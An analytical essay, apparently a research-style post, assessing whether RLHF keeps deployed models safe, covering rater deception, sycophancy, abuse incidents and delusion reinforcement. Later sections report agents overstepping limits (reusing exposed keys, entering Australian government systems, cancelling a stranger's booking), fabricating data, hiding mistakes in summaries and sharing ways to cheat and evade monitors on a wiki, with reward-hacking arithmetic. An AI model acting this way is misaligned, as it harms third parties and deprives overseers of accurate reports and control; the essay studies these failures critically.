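That calculation assumes a marker who knows the right answer. Benchmarks have one, but much of RLHF relies on people's preferences, and people can miss a wrong answer. If they mistake 7 in 10 wrong answers for right ones and reward them as right, a guess at 20% confidence scores an average of 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3) = 0.04, even with the 3-point penalty for the errors they catch. Guessing is then better than not answering again. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues more generally that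 RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

Calibration offers some evidence of this. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right, and likewise for other probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. RicG's opponent was right to count this against RLHF, but the charts cover the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, which users never see. A model could lose calibration there and still learn to say "I'm not sure" at the right moments.

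### Persuasive without being correct

If raters reward whatever convinces them, training might improve a model's persuasiveness more than its accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using ordinary training methods and no instruction to deceive. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Paid evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computing students had 10 minutes to check it.

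After RLHF, evaluators approved of the question-answering model's answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and of the programming model's code 14.3 points more often, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after training with a reward model built for the task. They also accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, while the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

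This would be strong support for RicG's argument, but the experiment may not be sound. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original conclusion. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The programming experiment also rewarded the model simply for passing the two easiest tests, which made the reward easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues chose this design because their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, but a developer who used real test suites would have avoided this weakness.

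The strength of the incentive depends on who rates the answers. Experts with time to check will penalise an invented citation that a hurried layperson would approve. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a riskier source of ratings, users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They argue that training on this feedback gives a model an incentive to deceive the users most vulnerable to deception, since those users will reward the deception. A developer can therefore weaken the incentive by choosing raters well, but not for questions that no rater can check.

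### Remedies

Asking a model to be honest helps a little. Ren and colleagues found that a system prompt telling two Llama 2 models to answer honestly raised their honesty scores on the MASK benchmark by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Changing the models' internal activity to resemble what it looks like when they are told to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Neither method came close to eliminating lies, and both models were already old.

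*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a larger effect from training a model to unlearn deception. On MASK questions about facts held out of training, the method halved the rate of lying in both models tested, but it reduced compliance with requests for disinformation by only a quarter. A low lie rate can also mean that a model has stopped working properly. One variant of the method appeared to make a model much more honest, but in 32% of cases the model's reasoning under pressure never ended, and about 10% of its replies answered a question nobody had asked.

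Developers might also try to detect lies from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%, at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did no better than chance on the misleading answers that had emerged in their own experiment. The bugs in that experiment cast some doubt on this result too, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a detector built on planted lies will work on lies that emerge without being planted.

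A different approach leaves the original answer unchanged and rewards the model for reporting honestly on it. Joglekar and colleagues, in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer, on request, with a report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. The reward for this confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting a fault. When the model had lied or cut corners in its answer, it often confessed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

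Confession seems best suited to the four categories that were so common in GPT-5.4. A model whose reasoning indicates that a statement is false, or that it never ran a search, has the information it needs to confess. Confession helps much less with errors the model cannot recognise. It also helps a user only if the product shows the confession, or uses it to withhold the answer and try again. Doing this for one reply in 100 would barely inconvenience users.

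### Results for newer models

Anthropic reports large improvements in its 2026 models on some kinds of invention. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for prompts that ask the model to use a tool it does not have. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in only 26.0% of cases, and earlier models often made up tool calls and their results. Mythos Preview avoided invention in 84.8% of cases, usually by saying that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative. When a prompt referred to a missing attachment or left a blank unfilled, Mythos Preview avoided invention 93.8% of the time.

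Mythos Preview also answered more questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, scoring 70.2% compared with about 46% for Opus 4.6. A model that knows more has less need to guess, but this score does not measure how often a model makes up an answer instead of admitting ignorance when it does not know, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in honesty.

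Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had a 92% honesty rate on MASK, according to the news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), which could not verify the figure independently. Anthropic also describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but rates Sonnet 5's overall alignment below that of its more capable recent models. People who choose the cheaper model may therefore get a less honest one.

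Progress was slower on questions that contain a false assumption. Mythos Preview handled these honestly 80.0% of the time, up from 76.0% for Opus 4.6. The test questions are presumably harder than most of what people ask, so the failure rate in daily use is probably lower than one in five. But good-faith users often make false assumptions without knowing it, and they are the least able to notice when the model fails to correct one.

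## Hate, flattery and harm to users in distress

Training on human judgements ought to work best against abuse, because a chatbot's threat to its user is obvious to anybody, whereas a rater can easily miss an invented reference. The 2023 forum post relied on that expectation, though its author knew of one exception.

### Bing Chat and the missing RLHF

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to a chatbot, internally named Sydney, inside its Bing search engine. Testers soon posted conversations in which it insulted and threatened them, and the LessWrong user evhub collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Zvi's *AI #1* retells the first case, in which Sydney found out that a man had published its instructions on Twitter and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you."

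That man was testing the bot's limits, but others were not. When one person asked about ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), the bot's replies were defensive and suspicious. In a log that appears to date from November 2022, a user said they wanted to report Sydney's behaviour to its creator, and it called them "either desperate or delusional". Microsoft said after the first week that chats of 15 or more questions could lead the bot to respond in an unintended tone, and that most people would never see this. Some commenters thought the prompts in the screenshots would have upset a person too. Another replied that the same prompts would not produce similar responses from ChatGPT or Claude. A user who gets annoyed with a chatbot's wrong answer is still acting in good faith, so at least some of these cases count as ordinary use.

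The forum post relied on an explanation by the writer Gwern Branwen, which Willison summarised in his blog post *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*. Gwern guessed that OpenAI had licensed Microsoft an advanced model but kept back the human feedback gathered for ChatGPT, and that Microsoft, in a hurry to beat Google, had trained the model only on sample dialogues. Later evidence fits this guess. A Microsoft engineer's talk about the training seemed to Gwern to describe only supervised learning. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre replies. Gwern then declared his hypothesis confirmed.

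The warning makes it very likely that Microsoft released the bot too early, and Gwern is probably right that it skipped RLHF, although "more training" could mean other things. Commenters on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* suggest other possible causes. Sydney may have been a larger model than ChatGPT, it could read what people had written about it online, and its standing instructions may have included resisting manipulation. With so many differences between the two bots, we can't tell how much of the contrast in their behavior was due to RLHF.

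A comment added about a year and a half later fits the explanation less well. It reports that people had found similar threatening and manipulative characters in newer models, including Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic did train with human feedback and a constitution. These models may have learned the character from transcripts of Sydney on the web. The comment doesn't say how often the character appeared, and some of those users were surely looking for it, so this shows only that RLHF and Constitutional AI don't remove it completely.

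### Gemini and Grok

Two later incidents involved models that had been through the usual training. In November 2024, Google's Gemini was helping a graduate student with coursework about older adults when it told him that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. Google said the reply was nonsensical and broke its policies. The case counts against the 2023 claim because the student had not asked for abuse and Google did not attribute the reply to a changed instruction. But one case from such a large service shows only that the rate of such replies is above zero.

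In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that answers people on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Some users had goaded it. Its developer, xAI, blamed a change outside the model that added instructions not to worry about causing offence and to match the tone of the posts Grok was replying to. If xAI is right, this was mainly a failure of the product. Training also hadn't taught the model to resist such instructions, but that weakness was already known from InstructGPT, which became more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

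### How often ChatGPT writes abuse

Incidents like these reach the press because they are shocking, so only a sample of ordinary traffic can show how common they are. Williams and colleagues found 63.4 cases of harassment, 39.0 of hate and 4.6 of extremism per 100,000 assistant turns in real conversations with GPT-5.4. They define harassment as abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at a person or group, and hate as similar content aimed at protected classes. Extremism covers praise, propaganda, recruitment or practical help for extremist causes.

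These rates include replies to everyone who asked for such output. The definition of harassment also doesn't require the user to be the target. If someone asks for a vicious message to an ex-partner and the model writes one, the reply counts as harassment. A threat against the user would fall into the same category, and the published rate doesn't separate the two.

The three rates add up to 107 per 100,000 if no reply falls into more than one category. About 91% of these replies would have to be false alarms or replies that users wanted to bring the total below the ceiling of 10 for minor failures, and about 99% to bring it below the ceiling of 1 for serious failures. The first is easy to believe and the second is possible, but confirming either would require a breakdown by users' intentions. Abuse is still the part of the 2023 list where the claim is most likely to be right.

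A model can treat people unfairly without writing anything hateful. Suppose two people with the same grades ask which career would suit them, and the model suggests surgery to Jack and nursing to Emily. Both answers are polite and defensible, so a grader that reads one reply at a time would pass them. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, none of which covers unequal treatment. Some unequal treatment should be included, because an employee who screened job applicants by name would often be breaking the law.

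Deployment simulation could be adapted to look for it by replaying each conversation twice, changing only the user's name, and comparing the answers. If the model suggests surgery to 52% of Jacks and 48% of Emilys, a developer would need about 2,450 conversations under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dialect is harder to test, because rewriting a message in another dialect may also change its meaning.

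### Why approval rewards flattery

The definition in *Is behavioral safety “solved” in non-adversarial conditions?* also required a model to do its best to be "helpful and friendly". These aims conflict when a user is wrong. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests, and training on approval tends to encourage it.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that asking raters which of two replies is better loses most of what they value but still captures agreement with the user, because agreement looks like quality. This can happen even if raters care only about truth. Suppose users are right in 80% of the conversations that raters judge. Replies that agree with the user will usually be better, so a reward model can predict raters' choices more accurately by giving points for agreement itself. In the other 20% of conversations,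 those points go to replies that endorse a mistake.

The formula for the best possible model under RLHF shows when training makes this worse. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's view and 0 if it doesn't, and let w = exp(r/β), the factor by which training multiplies a reply's probability before rescaling. Then

share of endorsing replies after training = share before + cov(A, w) / average of w

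where both the covariance and the average are taken over replies from the starting model. The covariance is positive when endorsing replies have a higher w on average, whatever the reason. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out to trace the same path, from comparisons to a biased reward model and from there to a more sycophantic assistant.

A slight preference for flattery among raters can make a model flatter users much more often. If two replies are otherwise equal and raters choose the flattering one 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that reply a reward 0.2 points higher. A model that starts out flattering users in 20% of its replies would do so in 23% after training at β = 1, but in 65% at β = 0.1.

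*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. That is true if the extra data comes from the same kind of rater answering the same question. But the covariance could become negative if raters were told to penalise flattery, or if a model compared replies using a principle against flattery.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, wrote 360 prompts that invited a language model to endorse a doubtful belief, pass a moral verdict for the user or take over a personal decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a working reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not substantially change the share of bad ones, as would be expected if the score gap between good and bad replies to these prompts were about zero.

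Users' ratings were a worse guide. Conversations on Claude.ai that risked distorting someone's beliefs or decisions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those where the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted against their own values or judgement, and many of those users said they regretted it.

### How often models flatter, and what it does

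In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in simulated conversations. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that every model tested except OpenAI's o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, and the researchers warn that the absolute scores aren't meaningful, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

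Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, the user wanted advice on what to do in their own life. A grader judged that Claude had been sycophantic in 9% of those, or roughly 3,400. That is about 530 per 100,000 of the filtered conversations, and any sycophancy outside the advice conversations would raise the rate.

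The rate was 25% for advice about relationships and 38% for spirituality. In typical relationship cases, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Overpraising a poem is a minor fault at most, but when a model tells a user as fact, without good basis, that their partner is manipulating them, the reply also counts as a fabrication.

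Anthropic then tried to reduce flattery in relationship advice. It generated conversations in which users push back, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. The model in training wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution, a method close to the Constitutional AI of 2022. To test this, Anthropic took real conversations in which an earlier Claude had flattered the user and had newer models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered half as often as Opus 4.6.

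Claude Opus 4.7 also improved on other subjects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, whereas Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout. Much else had changed between the two Opus models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new data caused the improvement. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that comparisons can never reduce sycophancy. Training can also increase sycophancy, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

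*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on the effects of flattery, in which people discussed a conflict in a live chat with a model that was either sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on their ratings afterwards, adjusted for attitudes to AI, demographics and personality. The 95% intervals come from the reported standard errors.

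| Rating | Effect of sycophancy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How right the participant felt | +1.06 | 0.81 to 1.30 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.51 | −0.78 to −0.25 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.38 | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.51 | 0.26 to 0.76 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the model that had made them less willing to make peace. A company that trained a model on those ratings would reinforce this effect. The ratings measure intentions right after a chat, so the effect on later behavior could be smaller, or larger if people chatted with the model again.

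### Crisis and dependence in real use

An agreeable reply can be dangerous for somebody who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's estimates from October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania (560,000 people), 0.15% show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm (1.2 million), and 0.15% show signs of emotional dependence (1.2 million). The estimates are rough and the groups overlap.

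These figures count everyone who may need a good reply, whether or not they got one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. How many bad replies remain depends on the starting rate. If one in ten replies to people with suicidal thoughts had fallen short before this work, between 2% and 3.5% still would. At one reply per person per week, that would be 24,000 to 42,000 bad replies a week.

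OpenAI had also changed the product. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) says the company began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models. Any improvement in users' experience may therefore come from this switch as well as from better training.

Williams and colleagues counted 5.2 replies per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic that mirrored, reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. That is about 36 cases in 700,000 turns, which puts the lower 95% bound at about 3.6 per 100,000. Confirming a paranoid person's fears can plausibly do serious harm to their health, so this one category appears to exceed the ceiling of 1 per 100,000 for serious failures. The rate would fall below that ceiling only if more than four in five of the cases were false alarms, or help for somebody such as a novelist writing a paranoid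 character.

The rate for emotional reliance was 32.1 per 100,000 turns, up from 12.6 for GPT-5.2. This category covers replies that encourage harmful dependence, exclusivity or manipulation in the user's relationship with the assistant. The rates are based on about 225 cases in 700,000 turns for the new model and about 25 in 200,000 for GPT-5.2, a far larger difference than chance would produce. The simulation had forecast a rate of 10.6, which would have made the new model look slightly safer than GPT-5.2 in this respect.

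Unsafe replies about self-harm were rarer, at 3.7 per 100,000 turns. But if, for illustration, people in crisis sent 1 in 1,000 turns and received all of these replies, 3.7% of their turns would get an unsafe reply.

Sharma and colleagues studied a sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025, looking at whole conversations instead of single replies. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations and those where the user showed malicious intent, so this sample is closer to good-faith use than OpenAI's. A larger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

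For beliefs, "severe" means that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. The grader found this in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Claude rarely fabricated information, and most often it flattered users by agreeing with them. In one group of conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

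About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had come to believe something false. Some of these users had ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or confronted people. In another 0.018%, users had apparently acted against their own values. Claude had drafted many of the messages they regretted sending. Both rates are probably too low, because people who regret an action may never go back to tell the chatbot.

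The study also measured how often users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Those figures depend heavily on what users chose to ask for, so they are weaker evidence of misbehaviour. From this study, the table therefore includes only the figures on beliefs.

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, from OpenAI | Users with signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm | 800 million weekly users | 0.15% | 1.2 million a week |
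| Williams and colleagues | Replies that reinforced delusions or similar beliefs | 700,000 turns | 5.2 per 100,000 | 36 |
| Williams and colleagues | Replies that encouraged emotional reliance | 700,000 turns | 32.1 per 100,000 | 225 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 1.5 million conversations | 76 per 100,000 | 1,140 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations where the user apparently adopted a false belief | 1.5 million conversations | 48 per 100,000 | 720 |
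| Anthropic | Sycophantic conversations | 37,657 requests for guidance | 9% | 3,400 |

A rate per conversation is higher than a rate per turn, because a conversation contains many replies. But even if each of the 720 conversations contained only one bad reply, the average conversation on Claude.ai would need more than 48 replies to bring the rate below 1 per 100,000 turns. Many of the 720 in fact contained dozens of exchanges and repeated validation. Sharma and colleagues warn that their graders don't give precise estimates, and not every false belief harms someone's health or finances. Still, Claude would pass at the serious grade only if most of the cases were excluded.

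The problem may also have been growing. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain the rise. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but users may also have become more willing to say they were struggling, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

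### Long conversations

A model that responds well at first can respond badly later in a conversation. Bowman and colleagues describe a typical pattern with simulated users who seemed delusional. The model first questioned the belief and suggested that the user get help, but when the user ignored this, it became more encouraging within a few turns. One simulated user, who had apparently stopped taking an antipsychotic drug, believed that an acquaintance could put out streetlights by walking under them. GPT-4.1 praised the user's courage and said that the user and the acquaintance were part of "something much bigger".

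Even o3, the least sycophantic model tested, failed with a simulated cancer patient who believed that her oncologist was poisoning her. Her story grew to include her ex-husband, several murders and organised crime. The model, which was told to emphasise empathy, validated her fears throughout and gave detailed advice on collecting evidence.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conversations. Most groups of conversations that could distort beliefs got worse as they went on, with users building on each confirmation. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not.

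A model writes each reply to fit everything before it, including its own earlier replies, so once it has agreed that the neighbours are spies, it is likely to keep agreeing. The risk of a first concession also grows with the length of the conversation. If the risk is 1% per reply, the chance of at least one concession in 50 replies is about 39%. Training that reduced the risk per reply to 0.1% would cut this to about 5%.

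Length may not be the only cause, because people in serious trouble probably have longer conversations. The simulations partly address this, since the model's behaviour changed while the simulated person stayed the same. But that person's claims also became more extreme over time. A cleaner test would put the same worrying message at the start of one conversation and after 50 ordinary exchanges in another, then compare the replies.

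### Whether these users would have been in distress anyway

One objection to all these figures is that troubled people use chatbots as they use telephones, and would have been troubled without them. The objection is right about OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis. Any service with 800 million weekly users will have many who are suicidal or psychotic, and counting them doesn't show whether ChatGPT made them worse.

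This objection is much weaker against the counts of bad replies. The 2023 claim was about how a model behaves, so a reply that confirms a delusion counts against that claim whether or not the delusion would have faded otherwise. Similarly, a pharmacist who hands a suicidal customer the wrong medicine has behaved badly even if the customer was already suicidal. Bad replies also matter most for users in distress.

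It is harder to tell how much harm these replies cause. The experiment on personal conflicts had a comparison group, so it shows that flattery can change people's judgement, but it did not study people in crisis. In the Claude conversations, some users blamed Claude for messages they had sent, while most of those who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. Neither reaction shows what these users would have done or believed without Claude.

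Some users may have been better off because they had a chatbot to talk to. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, such as friends or professionals, and that some used Claude because they could not get or afford a professional. It acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead, and it proposes follow-up interviews. Interviews would show what people did next, but separating the model's effect from people's existing troubles would require random assignment. During a gradual release, a developer could give a less sycophantic version to randomly chosen users first, then compare how both groups were doing some weeks later.

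## Unauthorised and unlawful actions by agents on ordinary tasks

An agent can steal or otherwise break the law itself, while a chatbot that just writes text can only explain how to. Users can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but by the time they read an agent's report, the agent may have already deleted a file or made a payment.

An action is unauthorised if it goes beyond what the user, or the owner of the system it affects, has permitted. Some unauthorised actions only break an instruction, such as putting a file on a public website when the user wanted it to stay on one computer. Others may be crimes. In many countries, entering a computer system without permission is an offence even if the intruder takes nothing of value. The test applies the same standard to an agent here as to the user's employee.

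An agent working through hundreds of steps has hundreds of chances to exceed what the user permitted. It has even more when its first approach fails, because it usually tries another. If each attempt has a 1% chance of overstepping, an agent that makes 20 attempts has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once. Good-faith users often set tasks that lead to repeated attempts without knowing it, because a file is missing or nobody has published the figure they want.

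### How training pays for shortcuts

Developers train agents largely on tasks whose results a program or another model can check. The agent gets 1 point if the result passes and 0 if it doesn't, usually regardless of how it got there. An agent asked to make software pass its tests can repair the software, or it can alter the tests, which is reward hacking. Both earn the point, so training makes both more likely.

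The formula for RLHF also fits this training. It multiplies the probabilities of honest successes and successful shortcuts by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Both become more likely, and failed attempts become less likely.

Suppose an agent initially takes an unauthorised shortcut in 0.1% of its attempts at any task, and the shortcut always passes the check. Its other attempts are honest, and it reports when they fail. With β at 0.1, passing multiplies the weight of a course of action by e^10, or about 22,000.

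| Task | Honest successes before training | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.5% |
| Impossible by permitted means | 0% | 0.1% | 95.7% |

Cheating never earns more reward than honest success. Agents come to rely on shortcuts only on tasks where honest work seldom succeeds, because honestly reporting failure earns no reward.

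A developer can change the rewards by adding another grader that reads the agent's steps and deducts 2 points whenever it detects the shortcut. On the impossible task, training then makes the shortcut rarer only if the grader detects it more than half the time. With a detection rate of 40%, the shortcut's frequency still rises from 0.1% to 0.73%, while with a detection rate of 90% it falls to about 3 in 10 million.

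Rewarding the agent for admitting failure also reduces shortcuts. With half a point for reporting failure, its shortcut rate on the impossible task after training is 12.9% instead of 95.7%, even if its shortcuts are never caught. But it also gives up on 53% of its attempts at the hard task, compared with under 1% without the half point, so a company that sells agents has a reason to keep that reward small.

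These calculations treat each task separately, but a real model carries habits from one task to another. Strictly speaking, reward hacking happens only in training and testing, because a customer's agent isn't scored. But the customer may still encounter the habits it leaves behind, such as persisting after the permitted options have run out.

### Cases that began with a harmless task

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unintended behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will disclose such cases. Two of the reports begin with questions a reference librarian might get.

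In one of the six incidents, a model was asked to find earnings figures for a county in California. According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the model found an exposed API key (a password that lets one program use another's service) and used it without authorisation. It still couldn't get the figures, so it invented them and presented them as data from the source named in the question. In the summary, OpenAI calls the question routine but doesn't say who asked it. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes all six incidents as involving models under test.

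The agent misused somebody else's key and also fabricated information, which models already commonly do in chat. Anyone who received the answer would have had no reason to suspect either.

The other question asked for the names and identification numbers of lakes larger than 5 million square metres. An unreleased model found the correct answer by running a program, but the instructions also asked for a citation from a web browser. The model uploaded a file to the internet, without asking, so that it could cite the file. This did little harm, since the answer was right. But the citation led back to the model's own work, so readers could not use it to check the answer against an independent source. This looks like reward hacking, because the model followed the wording of the instruction but defeated its purpose.

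The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an October 2025 test of whether a model could cite public data, which appears to be the lakes case. OpenAI discovered the lakes and county cases on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. If the October test is the lakes case, the behaviour went unnoticed for about seven months.

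Two of the other incidents also began with missing or inaccessible files. In April 2026, a group of agents had to complete a workbook together using only local files. They struggled to share the files, so one agent put them on the public internet and sent the others a link. In the other incident, models in separate training runs were missing input files and used one of OpenAI's internal software repositories as a message board to ask each other for help, but they never recovered the files.

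The last two reports concern concealment. When an agent on a long task runs out of room for text, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions into these summaries to hide mistakes from the user, for example by inventing missing historical data without disclosing it. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased research model had inserted instructions to disregard its normal constraints. An employee who left notes like these for whoever took over the work would be committing fraud in some jobs and would be fired from most others.

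### The Australian agencies

The most serious case that began with an ordinary request rather than a security test involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the model was supposed to use publicly available statistics.

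The model had trouble getting the figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one agency, then gained access to non-public material through a statistics service run by another, Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

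OpenAI writes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation". It also told a parliamentary hearing that the breaches happened during evaluation of an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The incident therefore occurred in testing rather than customer use, but any health economist or journalist could have asked the same question.

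OpenAI's models also reached systems at several other Australian agencies while looking for similarly routine information. One was researching wildfire statistics, and others retrieved aggregate results from a health survey in Victoria. Fortune (2026) reports that Kenneth DeGraff, an outside researcher, found more agents searching the web for exposed keys and reusing them, as the model in the county case did.

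The Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breaches accidental. They were accidental in that nobody at OpenAI wanted them, but an employee who was sent to look up public statistics and came back with a government agency's internal files could not call that an accident. The case clearly meets the test's definition of a bad action, however Australian law applies to companies and their software.

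OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. When it first notified Services Australia, on 10 September, it said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, it said the model had accessed some. The error may have been innocent, but it is a reason to be cautious about a developer's account of any incident that only the developer has investigated.

### The German wiki and a customer's gym

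In another case, OpenAI's agents used somebody else's website to help each other cheat on evaluation tasks. In the spring of 2026, they began writing on DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months, sharing ways to cheat and to hide this from human monitors. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

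Anyone may edit DseWiki, so this was closer to vandalism than to unauthorised access. It is less informative than the Medicare case about what happens when someone asks an innocent question, but it is the clearest evidence of reward hacking because the agents wrote down that they were trying to beat the evaluation.

OpenAI's agents also broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test under reduced safeguards at the time, so that breach is not evidence about ordinary use.

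A smaller incident did involve a customer, a man named Andrew who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym session. TechSpot reports that his agent found a flaw in the booking system and tested it by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list. It told Andrew that he had moved up to third. When he asked it to reverse the cancellation, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

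The person who lost the place wasn't part of the conversation and couldn't object. User ratings would be a poor guide to such cases, because the user benefits from an action that harms someone else. Andrew minded, but another customer might have given the agent a positive rating.

| What the agent was working on | What it did without permission | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings figures for a county | Used an exposed key, then invented the figures | Testing, according to Engadget |
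| A list of large lakes | Uploaded a file to have something to cite | Testing |
| A shared workbook | Put local files on the public internet | Inside OpenAI |
| Spending on skin medicines | Accessed a government agency's internal files | Testing |
| Evaluation tasks | Filled a stranger's wiki with tips on cheating | Testing |
| A gym waiting list | Cancelled another person's place | Customer use |

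The test covers the product as people use it, so strictly only the gym case counts. The other cases are still relevant to the 2023 claim because most show how trained models handled requests that a good-faith user might make. They can't show how often such behaviour occurs. OpenAI gave the same warning about its own reports, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes.

### Whether to blame RLHF

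A defender of the 2023 claim could reply that models learned to take shortcuts from training on task success, not from RLHF or Constitutional AI, and that the forum post never said every kind of training was safe. This reply has some merit, because Claude 4's safety training hardly covered agents.

But the claim was that these techniques are sufficient, and developers who want useful agents will always train them on tasks. A method that keeps a model honest only until it gets that training isn't sufficient for agents. The reply better defends Anthropic's narrower statement that ordinary RLHF had been enough for models people mostly used for chat, though the evidence on invented facts already counts against that statement.

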